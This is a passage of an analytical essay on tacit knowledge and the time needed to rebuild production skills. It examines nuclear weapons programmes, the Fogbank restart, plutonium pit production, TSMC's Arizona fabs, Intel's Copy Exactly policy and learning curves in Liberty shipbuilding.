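Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argued that the tacit knowledge in weapons work lies largely in how groups deal with each other. MacKenzie and Spinardi had described an example. When a factory found a slight defect in a part, it reported the defect to the designers, who judged whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon. A designer needs to know how much to rely on a particular factory's description, and the factory needs to know what is worth reporting. If Sims is right, a country that replaced every departed expert with an equally skilled newcomer would still have to wait while the newcomers learned to work together.

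Some of that shared knowledge could have been written down. A person may not know which office to telephone simply because nobody has told them, and an AI with access to the correspondence might work it out. Learning whose judgement to trust seems harder to speed up, because it depends on seeing how often each person turns out to be right.

In 2013 the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published a more practical assessment, Michael Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Dennis concluded that a programme without the necessary tacit knowledge will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but that this lack alone is unlikely to stop it. He called missing know-how a "show slower". He cites MacKenzie and Spinardi's article and uses many of the same histories, so his agreement with them adds less than a separate investigation would. He also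 simplifies some of their findings. For example, he says it takes roughly ten years to train a designer, but leaves out that their interviewees considered a newcomer useful after five.

Dennis adds that American physicists in the 1930s often built amateur radios as a hobby, so many who joined the wartime project could already solder and read a circuit diagram. Instructions that were perfect for them would have left out a great deal that other readers needed.

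He also argues that knowledge can stop being tacit as technology improves. PCR, a method for copying DNA, at first worked only for the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, so a new user only has to learn to operate it. An AI that could not teach a skill might still help design equipment that made the skill unnecessary, although someone would have to build and test it.

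R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, argued that technical skill is no longer much of a barrier. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied how 20 countries developed the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", a level that many developing countries could now reach. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he and his colleagues had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He said that technology was a barrier at first, but that the barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up.

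Kemp and MacKenzie disagree less than they seem to. They studied different tasks: Kemp looked at producing nuclear material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly at designing weapons. Both held that a team can recreate the skill without help from an earlier team. They differ mainly on how long that takes, and the weapons programmes don't provide enough evidence to decide. India's and South Africa's took longer than the American, Soviet, British and French ones, but both countries started before the change that Kemp describes was complete, and neither had the resources of wartime America.

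Kemp named one remaining difficulty for states, knowing how to run a research and development programme. He thought Libya, and possibly Iraq, had fallen short in this because of their political and bureaucratic institutions. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly concluded that the original problems needed a large, complex organization, and Sims emphasized dealings between groups. An adviser could describe a good organization in detail, but the managers and staff would still have to learn to work in it.

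These explanations can be hard to tell apart, as in the case of Iraq. By the Gulf War of 1991 it had bought much equipment but had not produced enough nuclear material for one bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi emphasise the time its staff needed to learn to use what it had bought. Dennis blames its choice of a very slow enrichment method, and Kemp suspects its institutions were at fault. All three may be right. Better advice could have changed the choice of method immediately, but the staff would still have needed time to learn to use the equipment.

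States have also shortened the wait by training people before they needed them. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost always relied on their own citizens, many of whom had trained abroad, and almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. South Africa sent students overseas in the early 1960s, about ten years before its weapons programme began, and five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The eight years from the start of the programme to a finished weapon therefore understate how long South Africa spent building up skill.

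### Fogbank

The United States has tried to restart nuclear weapons work that it once did routinely. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. American factories made it in the 1980s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons, began a programme in 2000 to extend the W76's life, it needed to make Fogbank again. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what happened.

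According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank, a material used in the W76 warhead, and nearly all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The old facilities had closed in the 1990s, so the agency had to build a new one. It finished the first refurbished W76 in September 2008, a year late, and spent $69 million solving Fogbank production problems.

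Lost tacit knowledge may not have caused the delay to the warhead, because the new facility opened about a year late and that alone could account for the whole delay. GAO blamed an unrealistic construction schedule, disagreements over how to apply safety guidelines, and a programme manager without the authority to manage the construction schedule. The Arms Control Association also blamed the timetable, the safety disputes and poor oversight. The $69 million is probably a better measure of the lost knowledge than the delay, because the agency spent it on the production problems, though some of those problems might have arisen even with the original staff.

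At the start of the programme, the NNSA ranked Fogbank among its greatest risks and planned three precautions. It would build the new facility early enough to fix any problems, practise in an existing pilot plant during construction, and consider developing an alternative material. But the facility was late, the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned, and it did not turn to the alternative, which was cheaper and easier to produce, until a late stage. GAO thought the NNSA might have avoided the delay and extra cost if it had carried out the plan properly.

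An AI adviser in 2000 might well have recommended the same three precautions. It could not have recovered records that no longer existed, and unless it could work out the missing method from theory, it would have needed experiments in the pilot plant. The agency already had a sensible plan and a place to practise, but it seems to have lacked someone with the authority to make sure the work happened on time.

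Two other warhead programmes help show how unusual Fogbank was. The earlier refurbishment of the W87 warhead ran about two years late, compared with one year for Fogbank, and more than $300 million over budget. GAO attributed many of its problems to weak management and unclear leadership. On the B61 bomb, the NNSA planned to reuse an existing material, found that it could not, and then failed to produce a substitute, which added $11 million to the cost. The laboratories and factories had asked for until September 2008 to finish the first refurbished bomb, but the agency set a date of June 2006.

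The B61 programme met its deadline largely because the requirements changed. The NNSA had been testing the substitute against conditions that dated from the 1960s and that the military no longer expected. US Strategic Command, which sets the requirements, took two years to tell the agency this and two more to change the rule. The agency then went back to the original material, and the government cut the number of bombs by about two-thirds. Poor supervision also contributed to the trouble, because the officer who was supposed to oversee the work for the Air Force lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so.

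Some people have read Fogbank as a sign that the American weapons complex was losing its ability to work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that the conclusions in one press account about the complex's technical health went beyond the evidence. GAO's findings give that objection some support. The complex did lose records and staff, but a programme that kept both could have had much the same construction delay.

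### Restarting plutonium pits

The United States is now trying to carry out a much larger restart, re-establishing regular production of plutonium pits, the cores of thermonuclear weapons. According to The Washington Times (2025), the law required the NNSA to make at least 10 pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in fiscal 2025 and 30 in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. When the newspaper asked in October 2025 whether the agency had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to say, citing classification.

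In April 2026 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told a congressional committee that Los Alamos had "just begun" producing pits (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*). If he was right, the laboratory almost certainly missed its targets for the previous two years. Officials now aim to produce 100 pits during the current administration and 80 a year by 2030.

The second of those targets will be hard to meet for reasons unrelated to how fast technicians learn. Under the plan described in Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA Update*, Los Alamos would make 30 pits a year and a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina would make 50. But SRS Watch's *GAO* (2026), a campaign group's account of a February 2026 audit, reported that the start of operations at the Savannah River plant had slipped to 2035. Unless that date moves earlier, Los Alamos would have to make well over twice its planned share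 to reach 80 a year by 2030.

Planning has lagged as well as construction. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) described auditors' findings on 12 NNSA projects whose designs were still being defined. Eight were on hold, undergoing design changes, facing design difficulties or being assessed for how such problems would affect cost and schedule. NNSA also still lacked the integrated master schedule for its plutonium work that GAO had recommended in 2020. As of April 2026, GAO was still waiting for a full estimate of pit production's lifetime cost.

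These delays make it difficult to see how much skill matters. Even if every technician were fully qualified tomorrow, they would have nowhere to work at the Savannah River plant, but training would determine when work could start if the building were ready before the staff. To judge whether the building or training is more likely to be the limit, the NNSA would need to compare when the rooms will be ready with how many people are in training and how long each takes to qualify. In a 2026 report on the agency's scientific and engineering capabilities, GAO recommended that it analyse its workforce needs, which suggests that it had not yet done enough of this work.

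Security clearances can make training look slower than it is. People without a clearance usually cannot watch an experienced technician do classified work, so they spend months waiting for approval before they can start practising. Better teaching would not shorten that wait, but employers can avoid some of it by recruiting early and providing unclassified training in the meantime, much as South Africa trained scientists abroad before its weapons programme existed.

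Defense Daily reported that the contractor running Los Alamos had begun moving the laboratory's plutonium facility to round-the-clock work, and that government inspectors had seen significant changes to equipment in some of its rooms. Running day and night gets more use out of a scarce building, but it also takes more qualified people to fill the extra shifts. Staff probably can't practise in a room while it is being refitted.

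## TSMC in Arizona: moving a working factory to a new workforce

The American weapons agency had lost most of its records and experts when it tried to make Fogbank again. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design, had both when it decided to build a factory near Phoenix, Arizona. It owned the process, employed the people who ran similar factories, could fly staff in either direction, and wanted the new factory to succeed. If missing know-how still caused a long delay there, secrecy and incomplete instructions would be poor explanations.

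### What yield measures

A chip factory, or fab, makes many copies of a chip at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines repeatedly add films of material, print patterns on them and etch parts away, while overhead rails carry the wafers between machines. Yield is the share of the chips that work.

A very small error matters because a chip goes through so many steps. Suppose that a chip must survive n steps, and that it survives each with probability p, whatever happened at the others. Then:

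yield = pⁿ

If chips go through 500 steps and have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each one, about 61 per cent of them work. At 99.8 per cent, only about 37 per cent do. Real defects are less evenly spread, but slightly worse habits at every station can still ruin much of a factory's output.

Some causes of low yield are hard to notice. By the 1990s Intel's engineers had found that air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water, which they had once treated as minor, affected their results. In one case the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. How often and how carefully technicians service a machine also matters. A high yield in a new plant is therefore good evidence that its staff have the skill to run the process, but a low yield could come from the staff, the machines or the water.

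Fair comparisons also require similar chips, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If 90 per cent of chips of one size work, only about 43 per cent of chips with eight times the area would work at the same defect density.

### Copy Exactly

In the 1980s, yields at Intel dropped each time the company moved a new technology into its factories. Staff called the dip the "Intel U" after its shape on a graph, according to Intel's technical journal (Intel, 1998). Yields fell partly because each factory made what it thought were improvements, such as choosing newer machines or changing recipes to suit its existing methods. In one generation of chips, a new factory started three months late while engineers solved a reliability problem, and it took about a year to match the original yields.

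Intel's answer was a policy called Copy Exactly. The new factory had to reproduce everything in the development plant that might affect the process, including the suppliers, the plumbing and the training methods. In a talk published by STVP (2024), a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, an Intel chief recalled that even the paint and the floor tiles were the same. When his managers asked whether they could vote on the idea, he made it clear that he would overrule them. He said the policy drove many of his engineers "nuts" because they wanted to adjust the settings at their own plants.

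Engineers at the new plant compared it with the original at four levels: the inputs to each machine, such as gas flow and temperature, then the result of each step, then small test structures on the wafer, and finally the finished chips. If something did not match, they had to find out why. They could not adjust another setting to compensate, because that might affect something nobody was measuring. The company did not allow a pump with fewer bends in its pipe, for example, even if the pressure came out the same. Managers had to formally review unavoidable differences, such as the mains voltage in Europe.

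The policy deals with what Collins called unrecognized knowledge. Intel deliberately copied a whole factory, so nobody had to know which bend in which pipe was important. The British laser builders had done the same by accident when they copied the short lead. Copying also made faults easier to find. When a subtle problem appeared in the metal lines of some chips, engineers only had to check the approved exceptions and look for copying mistakes, and within a week they had traced the problem to a typing error in a recipe.

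Intel reported that the dip in yield disappeared. This is the company's account of its own policy, and no factory used the old approach at the same time for comparison, so better machines or more experienced managers may explain part of the improvement. Still, the explanation is convincing, because engineers have far fewer possible causes to check when something goes wrong in an exact copy.

Copy Exactly requires a working factory to copy. Intel warned against using it while developing a new process, when engineers need freedom to experiment. If a superhuman adviser designed a new kind of factory, Copy Exactly could not be used to build the first one, although the second could be a copy of the first.

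### Six hundred trainees in Tainan

TSMC also modelled its Phoenix plant on its own working factories in Taiwan, according to *What Works in Taiwan Doesn’t Always in Arizona, a Chipmaking Giant Learns*, Arizona State University's summary of a newspaper report. It then sent its new American staff to learn in one of those factories.

The fullest account of the training comes from the technology news outlet Rest of World, which interviewed more than 20 current and former employees, American and Taiwanese, in late 2023 and early 2024. All spoke anonymously, and TSMC did not answer the outlet's questions. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, so the interviews are better evidence of the kinds of problems that could arise than of how common they were.

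In 2021 TSMC flew about 600 newly hired Americans to Tainan to train at Fab 18, its most advanced mass-production plant. The training typically lasted one to two years. Most meetings, guidelines and conversations were in Mandarin or Taiwanese. Each American was supposed to have a Taiwanese "buddy", but the buddies were often too busy to translate, or had just moved from another production line and did not know the work well. Trainees relied on Google Translate but could not upload work documents to it. One engineer copied Chinese text by hand into a handwriting-recognition program, with poor results. A manager told another engineer to follow the daily handover meeting by looking at the slides.

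These trainees were surrounded by explicit knowledge in a language they could not read. A good translation system inside the company's network would have removed much of this obstacle, and today's AI could probably provide one. It would have helped less with the trainees' other main complaint, that they mostly watched and rarely handled problems themselves. One engineer compared this to watching a mathematics teacher solve 500 problems on the board and then failing the test. TSMC was presumably cautious because a beginner's mistake on a production line can ruin a customer's wafers, but as a result trainees got much less than a year of practice from a year in the factory.

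The problem continued in Phoenix, where an American engineer said managers gave important tasks to the Taiwanese staff they trusted. Former American employees also alleged that engineers sometimes falsified or cherry-picked test data to please managers. If so, an AI adviser that learned from the factory's records would have learned some false information.

TSMC wanted to bring working practices from Taiwan as well as knowledge. Morris Chang, the company's founder, said that if a machine breaks down at one in the morning, it will be fixed the next morning in the United States and at two in Taiwan. An American technician may know how to repair the machine but not be at work at that hour. To change this, an employer has to offer different shifts or more pay rather than more training.

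### How late was the first plant?

When TSMC (2020) announced the plant in May 2020, it planned to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024. Construction started in April 2021. In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that production would probably slip to 2025. Gordon (2023) reported in Fortune that the company had been aiming for late 2024, so the delay could have been anywhere from a few weeks to a year.

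The delay was small by the company's own dates. When TSMC raised its planned American investment to $165 billion, it said the Arizona site had been in volume production since late 2024, within its original target. "Volume production" has no fixed threshold, so the plant may have been making few wafers at first. Even so, Arizona is a weaker example of a project delayed by a lack of skill than it seemed from the headlines of 2023.

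Liu blamed a shortage of workers with the expertise to install equipment in a "semiconductor-grade facility", meaning installers rather than machine operators. TSMC planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers "for a short period of time", and Quartz cited a Nikkei Asia report that more than 500 experienced workers would go. If brief training was enough, the local workers probably already had most of the skill and lacked experience with this kind of building.

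Construction unions disputed the explanation, complained of safety hazards and questioned whether TSMC was using the shortage as an excuse to bring in cheap labour. Liu also had a reason to stress difficulties outside the company's control, because he was asking governments to help with the higher cost of building abroad. But TSMC had to tell investors that it expected to be late, and it is unlikely to have done that just to win an argument with a union.

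The American engineers were ready before the factory, which was still under construction when they began moving from Tainan to Phoenix in late 2022. Some of those who were supposed to run the production lines worked remotely for Fab 18 instead, others helped oversee the builders, and a few collected rubbish. Training the operators had taken up to two years, but it overlapped with construction, so it does not seem to have delayed the factory's start.

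Other causes are harder to assess:

- **Suppliers.** Liu mentioned the immature local supply chain, but as a reason for higher costs, not for the later date.
- **Permits.** He did not mention them in his prepared remarks, though they may have slowed construction before 2023.
- **Subsidies.** Gordon reported unease over the conditions attached to American subsidies. Congress passed the subsidy law in 2022, and the proposed grant of up to $6.6 billion that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with TSMC* describes came later still. TSMC had started building in 2021, so it did not wait for the money, although uncertainty about it could have affected how fast the company spent.
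- **Labour disputes.** Thirteen former employees sued TSMC in 2024, alleging an "anti-American culture", according to Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025). Their complaint was about opportunities at work and does not explain a delay announced the year before.

Neither Liu nor any of these news reports attributed a share of the delay to training. Judging roughly from the dates, the installer shortage probably pushed back the final start date by months at most, out of about three and a half years between the start of construction and volume production. However, the original schedule may already have included time for some training, which would not show up as a delay.

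### Good yields from a mixed workforce

In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, the president of TSMC's American division, said on a webinar that the yield, or share of usable chips, from early production in Phoenix was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Fortune (2024) published the figure in a Bloomberg report that relied on one webinar participant. In July 2026 TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told Reuters that the first Arizona plant's yield was no worse than that of the flagship plant in Taiwan, according to Kommersant's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*.

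It's reasonable to accept that Phoenix matched Taiwan, although both figures come from executives with an interest in good news, and neither man, in these reports, named the chips he was comparing. The two statements agree, though they were made nearly two years apart. Apple, Nvidia and the plant's other customers would also soon notice if many of their chips failed.

It is less clear how much the plant's yields depended on the skill of American hires and how much on that of workers from Taiwan. In April 2024, Rest of World reported that about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. By May 2025, according to Axios, more than half of about 3,000 employees were American hires, and most of the rest were on temporary assignments to train new employees. The American share had grown, but the number of people from Taiwan may not have fallen, since it was about 1,100 in 2024 and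 could have been nearly 1,500 in 2025. World Journal's *台積建學徒制、加速培訓訓練模式 打造美人才供應鏈*, a Chinese-language report from July 2026, described the plant as relying mainly on engineers from Taiwan when production began.

TSMC therefore transferred the process by sending many of the people who knew it to Arizona. The yields show that a skilled team working beside local colleagues can run a copied factory well on another continent, but not how quickly the Americans could have reached the same yield on their own.

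Yield also doesn't measure the effort needed to achieve it, since a plant can reach a high yield with twice the usual staff or by running slowly. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that in October 2026 TSMC still expected higher costs at its overseas factories as more lines started up. Some of the extra cost may come from staff who are still learning, but in 2023 Liu blamed higher overseas costs on the plants' smaller size and the cost and immaturity of their supply chains.

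### The second plant

TSMC announced a second Arizona plant in late 2022 to make a more advanced generation of chips. If experience at the first plant helped a lot, the second should have gone faster.

| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2020 | Late 2022 |
| Early target for production | 2024 | 2026 |
| Equipment began moving in | End of 2022 | About October 2026 |
| Volume production | Late 2024 | Expected July to September 2027 |

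The engineering institution IET reported the early target of 2026 for the second plant in July 2023. UDN's *台積電美國新廠4日擴建典禮倒數 業界四大預測一次看* (2026) gives the date of the first plant's move-in ceremony. In October 2026 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that the company had finished building the second plant, was installing its equipment, and would start production slightly ahead of schedule, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. He was referring to a revised schedule, and the plant will be late compared with the original target.

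Both plants take between four and five years from announcement to volume production. But the stage that Liu worried about in 2023 looks much shorter at the second plant. At the first, about two years passed between the arrival of the first machines and volume production, and at the second TSMC expects nine to twelve months. The two-year figure may be too long, because the 2022 ceremony, which President Biden attended, was partly for show. In July 2023 Liu said the plant was only then entering the critical phase of installation. Counting from then, the first plant still took about a year and a half.

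The obvious explanation for the difference is experience, since the installers, local suppliers and managers had done the job before. But TSMC may also have waited until the second building was completely ready to move the machines in, whereas it moved them into the first while it was still under construction. The second plant would then look faster even if its installers were no more skilled. Production at the second plant had not begun by December 2026, so the comparison also depends on a forecast.

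By mid-2026, TSMC's managers talked most about limits other than workers' training. Huang named the supply of construction workers and local infrastructure as the physical constraints on expansion. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that a third plant was due to receive equipment in September 2027 and that work on the site of a fourth had begun.

The company was nevertheless trying to reduce its dependence on staff from Taiwan. World Journal described an apprenticeship programme and a set of faster courses that began in 2026. Apprentices are paid employees who train for 12 to 24 months, depending on the job, to maintain the building, service the machines or run the process. The faster courses include an 11-week one for production workers, which requires no degree or industry experience. Qualifying graduates of that course get an interview with TSMC.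 The course prepares people to start learning in the factory, which apprentices do as part of their training.

By the end of November 2026, three groups from Arizona State University's course for equipment technicians were working on the production line, according to UDN's *台積電攜手亞利桑那州立大學培訓設備技術員 三批學員已上線*. In December, WPXI's *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*, an Associated Press report, put TSMC's Arizona staff at 3,500, and the company expected to need almost 6,000 for its first three plants. An apprentice who started an 18-to-24-month programme that month would finish in mid-2028 at the earliest, well after the second plant is due to start. Until then, experienced staff will have to supervise the newcomers. Many of these supervisors will probably be from Taiwan, although TSMC's headcount does not show how many are working on the second plant.

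Teaching places are scarce too. Community colleges around Phoenix had trained about 900 people in a short introductory course since 2022, while about 4,000 applicants who had passed a screening test were still waiting. Better teaching materials or an AI tutor might shorten that queue, but the queue for practice on real machines would be harder to shorten, because a factory needs its machines for production and can spare only a limited number for beginners.

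TSMC's proposed plant in Texas shows how much time there may be to train people in advance. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* reported that construction would start in 2027 and commercial operation in 2031, with most spending on tools and equipment budgeted for 2030. TSMC has not committed to the plan, and it may have chosen the dates to suit demand. If the dates hold, an operator who needs two years of training could start as late as 2029 and be ready in time. That operator could train in Phoenix, in English, unlike Bruce, the pseudonymous engineer who told Rest of World about watching the teacher at the board.

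## Liberty ships: how much of a learning curve is workers learning

TSMC has so far opened too few plants in Arizona to show how much of a later plant's speed comes from experience. American shipyards in the Second World War left a much longer record because they built the same design hundreds of times. In 1941 the U.S. Maritime Commission began ordering a standard cargo vessel called the Liberty ship. Over four years 16 yards delivered 2,580 of them, by far the longest production run of any ship design up to then. Many of the builders were new to shipbuilding. The labour needed for each ship fell so far that economists came to treat the programme as a model case of learning by doing.

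A shipyard's output depends mainly on how many ways (berths for assembling hulls) it has and how long each hull occupies one. The Liberty yards shortened that time by welding large sections further inland and lifting them into place with cranes. Welding there was also easier because crews could turn the plates to suit an automatic machine or a welder working by hand. A Liberty ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welders did about a third of the direct labour. After a launch, crews usually laid the next keel on the same way within a day.

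### Fourteen per cent less labour per doubling

The most detailed figures are for the California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship) in Los Angeles. The economist Peter Thompson compiled them from the Commission's worksheets in the National Archives for *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997). Calship's first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and 273 days from keel to delivery. The yard then built 334 others before its last Liberty, which was delivered in May 1944 and took about 475,000 hours and 48 days.

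Going from 1 ship to 336 means doubling total output about 8.4 times, since 2^8.4 is roughly 336. Labour per ship fell to 27 per cent of its starting level. If every doubling multiplied labour by the same factor f, then f^8.4 = 0.27, so f is about 0.86 and the learning rate is about 14 per cent. The same sum for the other three of the four largest yards gives lower rates:

| Yard | Liberty ships | First ship (thousand hours) | Last ship | Best ship | Fall per doubling, first to last |
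|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 336 | 1,735 | 475 | 406 | 14% |
| Richmond No. 2 | 351 | 1,164 | 352 | 302 | 13% |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 284 | 1,199 | 465 | 412 | 11% |
| Oregon | 330 | 1,058 | 530 | 294 | 8% |

Calship has the steepest curve of the four partly because it started badly. Its first ship took 45 per cent more labour than Bethlehem-Fairfield's first, though the two yards' last ships took about the same. The calculated learning rate also depends heavily on which ship comes last. Oregon's final Liberty took 80 per cent more labour than its best one, and if the yard had finished on its best ship, its rate would have been 14 per cent instead of 8.

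Allen Searle's 1945 article in the *Monthly Labor Review*, the first well-known analysis, used data from individual yards and found that each doubling of cumulative output cut labour per ship by between 12 and 24 per cent. Calship's 14 per cent is near the bottom of that range, which is wide for yards building the same ship in the same years. A planner using Searle's lowest rate would have predicted that a yard's hundredth ship would take 43 per cent as much labour as its first, and one using his highest rate would have predicted 16 per cent.

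In 1965 Leonard Rapping tried to find out whether experience was really the cause. He fitted this equation to monthly data from fifteen yards:

y = A · e^(λt) · W^α · L^β · Y^γ

Here y is the tonnage a yard delivered that month, t is the date, W is the number of ways in use, L is hours of labour and Y is everything the yard had delivered before. The exponents α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to ways, labour and experience, and λ measures any steady improvement over time. Rapping's estimates of γ averaged 0.23, so a yard that had doubled its total output could deliver about 17 per cent more with the same ways and workers, using about 15 per cent less labour per ship. After he allowed for experience, the passage of time made no significant difference.

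The case for experience rests on ruling out other explanations. The number of shipways hardly changed within a yard, so extra equipment did not seem to explain the gain, and the passage of time did not explain it either. Rapping urged "extreme caution" in reading the results, though later writers mostly ignored the warning. The economist Robert Lucas called the Liberty ship data "the best evidence I know of" on productivity gained on the job, and praised the cleanness of the experiment.

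### Cranes, unfinished yards and cracked hulls

Thompson doubted that the experiment was clean, arguing that the number of shipways is a poor measure of a yard's equipment. Among seven large yards, the four with above-average productivity had about 41 tons of crane capacity per shipway, while the three below average had 27. Crane capacity mattered because it limited the size of the sections a yard could weld inland.

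Calship also kept adding buildings and equipment, little of which shows up in a count of ways. In early 1941 the Commission approved $9.1 million for the first ways and their supporting buildings, about a third of what it eventually approved for the yard. In January 1942, after Calship had laid 19 keels, the Commission approved $2.8 million for prefabrication buildings, electrical supply and automatic welding. In June, after 50 keels, it approved another $1.9 million for bigger cranes and more welding equipment.

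Investment in the yards rose as they built more ships, so the effects of the two are very hard to separate statistically. At Calship, the correlation between the logarithms of total ships built and total investment approved was 0.91. When Thompson fitted Rapping's equation to the yard, the exponent on experience was 0.30, and it was 0.34 when he replaced experience with investment. An analysis with data only on ships would therefore have credited experience with any gains from investment. Thompson pointed to a similar pattern at a modern chemical company, where Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen traced most of the fall in costs to research on production methods. The company did more of that research on the products it had made most of, so greater output appeared to lower costs.

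Managers may have learned which cranes they needed by building ships, in which case the equipment was also a result of learning. Thompson replied that the big investments followed unexpected orders. Calship won a contract for 109 more ships on 16 January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor, and the Commission approved the new buildings the same day. Another contract and more cranes followed together in June, after heavy losses to torpedoes in the Atlantic. The orders explain when the money came, but not how people knew what to buy. Howard Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted", and he went from yard to yard telling managers what other yards did better. That sounds like learning by managers, even if welders became no more skilled.

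The first ships also came from unfinished yards. Vickery said it took about a year to put in a yard and "get really producing". In January 1942 a yard at South Portland, Maine, was building four ships with three of its seven planned cranes working, and its crews were welding two of the ships largely by hand. At Calship, labour per ship varied erratically up to the twenty-first keel, laid at the end of January 1942, and then fell fairly steadily. The twentieth ship took 157 days, and the next, begun two weeks later, took 119. Workers do not become a quarter faster in two weeks, so it's reasonable to think that ships on some ways had the use of the cranes and prefabrication buildings while others were still waiting for them.

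Ships built faster also tended to be weaker. In January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady*, one day old, broke in two while moored in calm water in Oregon. By June 1946, 103 Liberty vessels had suffered fractures that sank or endangered them, and another 291 had suffered less dangerous fractures. Of Calship's 306 standard Liberties, 63 cracked. Thompson estimated that, for Calship vessels begun before May 1943, the chance of a fracture in two and a half years of service rose from about zero for those that had taken 1.25 million hours of direct labour to almost a third for those that had taken 350,000. Design changes that spring cut the chance for the 350,000-hour ships to about one in ten.

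Some of the cracks came from haste. Yards paid bonuses for fast work, some welders hid unfused metal under a thin surface weld, and at Calship some people had got friends or relatives to take their qualifying tests. Early in 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, told yards that finishing ships early mattered more than full durability. But late that year the yards also brought in more automatic welding machines, which were faster but weakened some joints, so the machines may have both reduced hours and caused cracks without anybody hurrying. Either way, part of the saving in labour came from making a worse ship. Thompson estimated that the extra labour due to the fractures was at most 3 per cent of the hours needed to build the first ship, and found that it stayed small even under very different assumptions about repairs.

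### How much this leaves for learning

In his 1997 draft, Thompson divided Calship's improvement among these causes and concluded that they left almost nothing for learning to explain. The unexplained part averaged about 5 per cent of the fall in hours and was never more than 10 per cent.

The first twenty ships account for a lot of that result. Hours per ship fell by 45 per cent over those ships, and Thompson attributed the entire drop to the unfinished yard. He assumed this because he had no direct measure of how much the missing cranes and buildings had slowed the work. But a learning curve also predicts the biggest savings at the start. At 14 per cent per doubling, hours per ship would have fallen by about 49 per cent, close to the actual drop. The sudden change at the twenty-first keel supports Thompson's explanation for some of the drop, but it would be surprising if several thousand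 workers had learned nothing in the year before it.

Another problem is that his estimates for the later ships seem to overstate the effect of equipment. They imply that 1 per cent more equipment cut the labour in a ship by 1.6 per cent, so doubling the equipment would have cut it by about two-thirds. Doubling equipment and workers together would have roughly quadrupled output. Cranes and sheds are unlikely to have done that alone. It seems more likely that the figure includes the effect of something else that grew along with the equipment, and experience is the obvious candidate.

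Thompson had to guess how quickly approved money became working equipment, and he described part of the exercise as "creative guesswork". To correct for errors in these guesses, he used the number of ships already built, together with the date, as a stand-in for equipment. This correction is sound only if experience did not itself reduce labour, which was the point in dispute. Without it, the effect of 1 per cent more equipment drops from 1.6 per cent to 1.3, which is still very large. Thompson showed convincingly that equipment accounted for much of the gain that economists had credited to experience, but his claim that equipment and the unfinished yard accounted for nearly all of it is weaker.

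The 2001 *Journal of Political Economy* version seems a little more cautious than the draft. The draft attributed "a large majority" of Calship's productivity growth to added equipment, while Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, summarises the published version as showing that added equipment explains "a large part" of the shipyards' productivity growth. The milder claim fits the evidence better, but it still means that Rapping's 15 per cent and Searle's 12 to 24 per cent are too high as estimates of how fast people learned.

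### Whether the yards forgot

If knowledge in a yard fades, a long gap between ships also slows the work that follows. Economists call this loss of knowledge organizational forgetting. They usually measure it by assuming that some fraction of past experience disappears each month and estimating which fraction best fits the data. C. Lanier Benkard's influential 2000 estimate for aircraft, which Ilzetzki cites, is 5 per cent a month. At that rate, a factory that stopped work for a year would keep about 54 per cent of its experience.

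*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used better data from the archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. It estimated rates of forgetting that were much smaller than earlier estimates and "may well be zero". A change of product can look like forgetting. Calship's best Liberty ship, delivered in June 1943, took 406,000 hours, and its last, ten months later, took 17 per cent more. By then the yard had built 30 tankers and was preparing for the heavier and more complex Victory ships, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that it had lost skill.

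Staff turnover is the most obvious way for a yard to lose what it has learned, because workers who leave take their skill with them. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple added turnover to Rapping's analysis, and his main findings held. Thompson examined turnover again in 2007 in connection with forgetting. If forgetting was close to zero, the yards kept what they had learned regardless of turnover, and the simplest explanation is that much of it was in the layout, equipment and routines.

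This is consistent with the case of Fogbank, the warhead material, because the shipyards never stopped and new workers joined crews that were already building the ship.

### A second shift that had only watched

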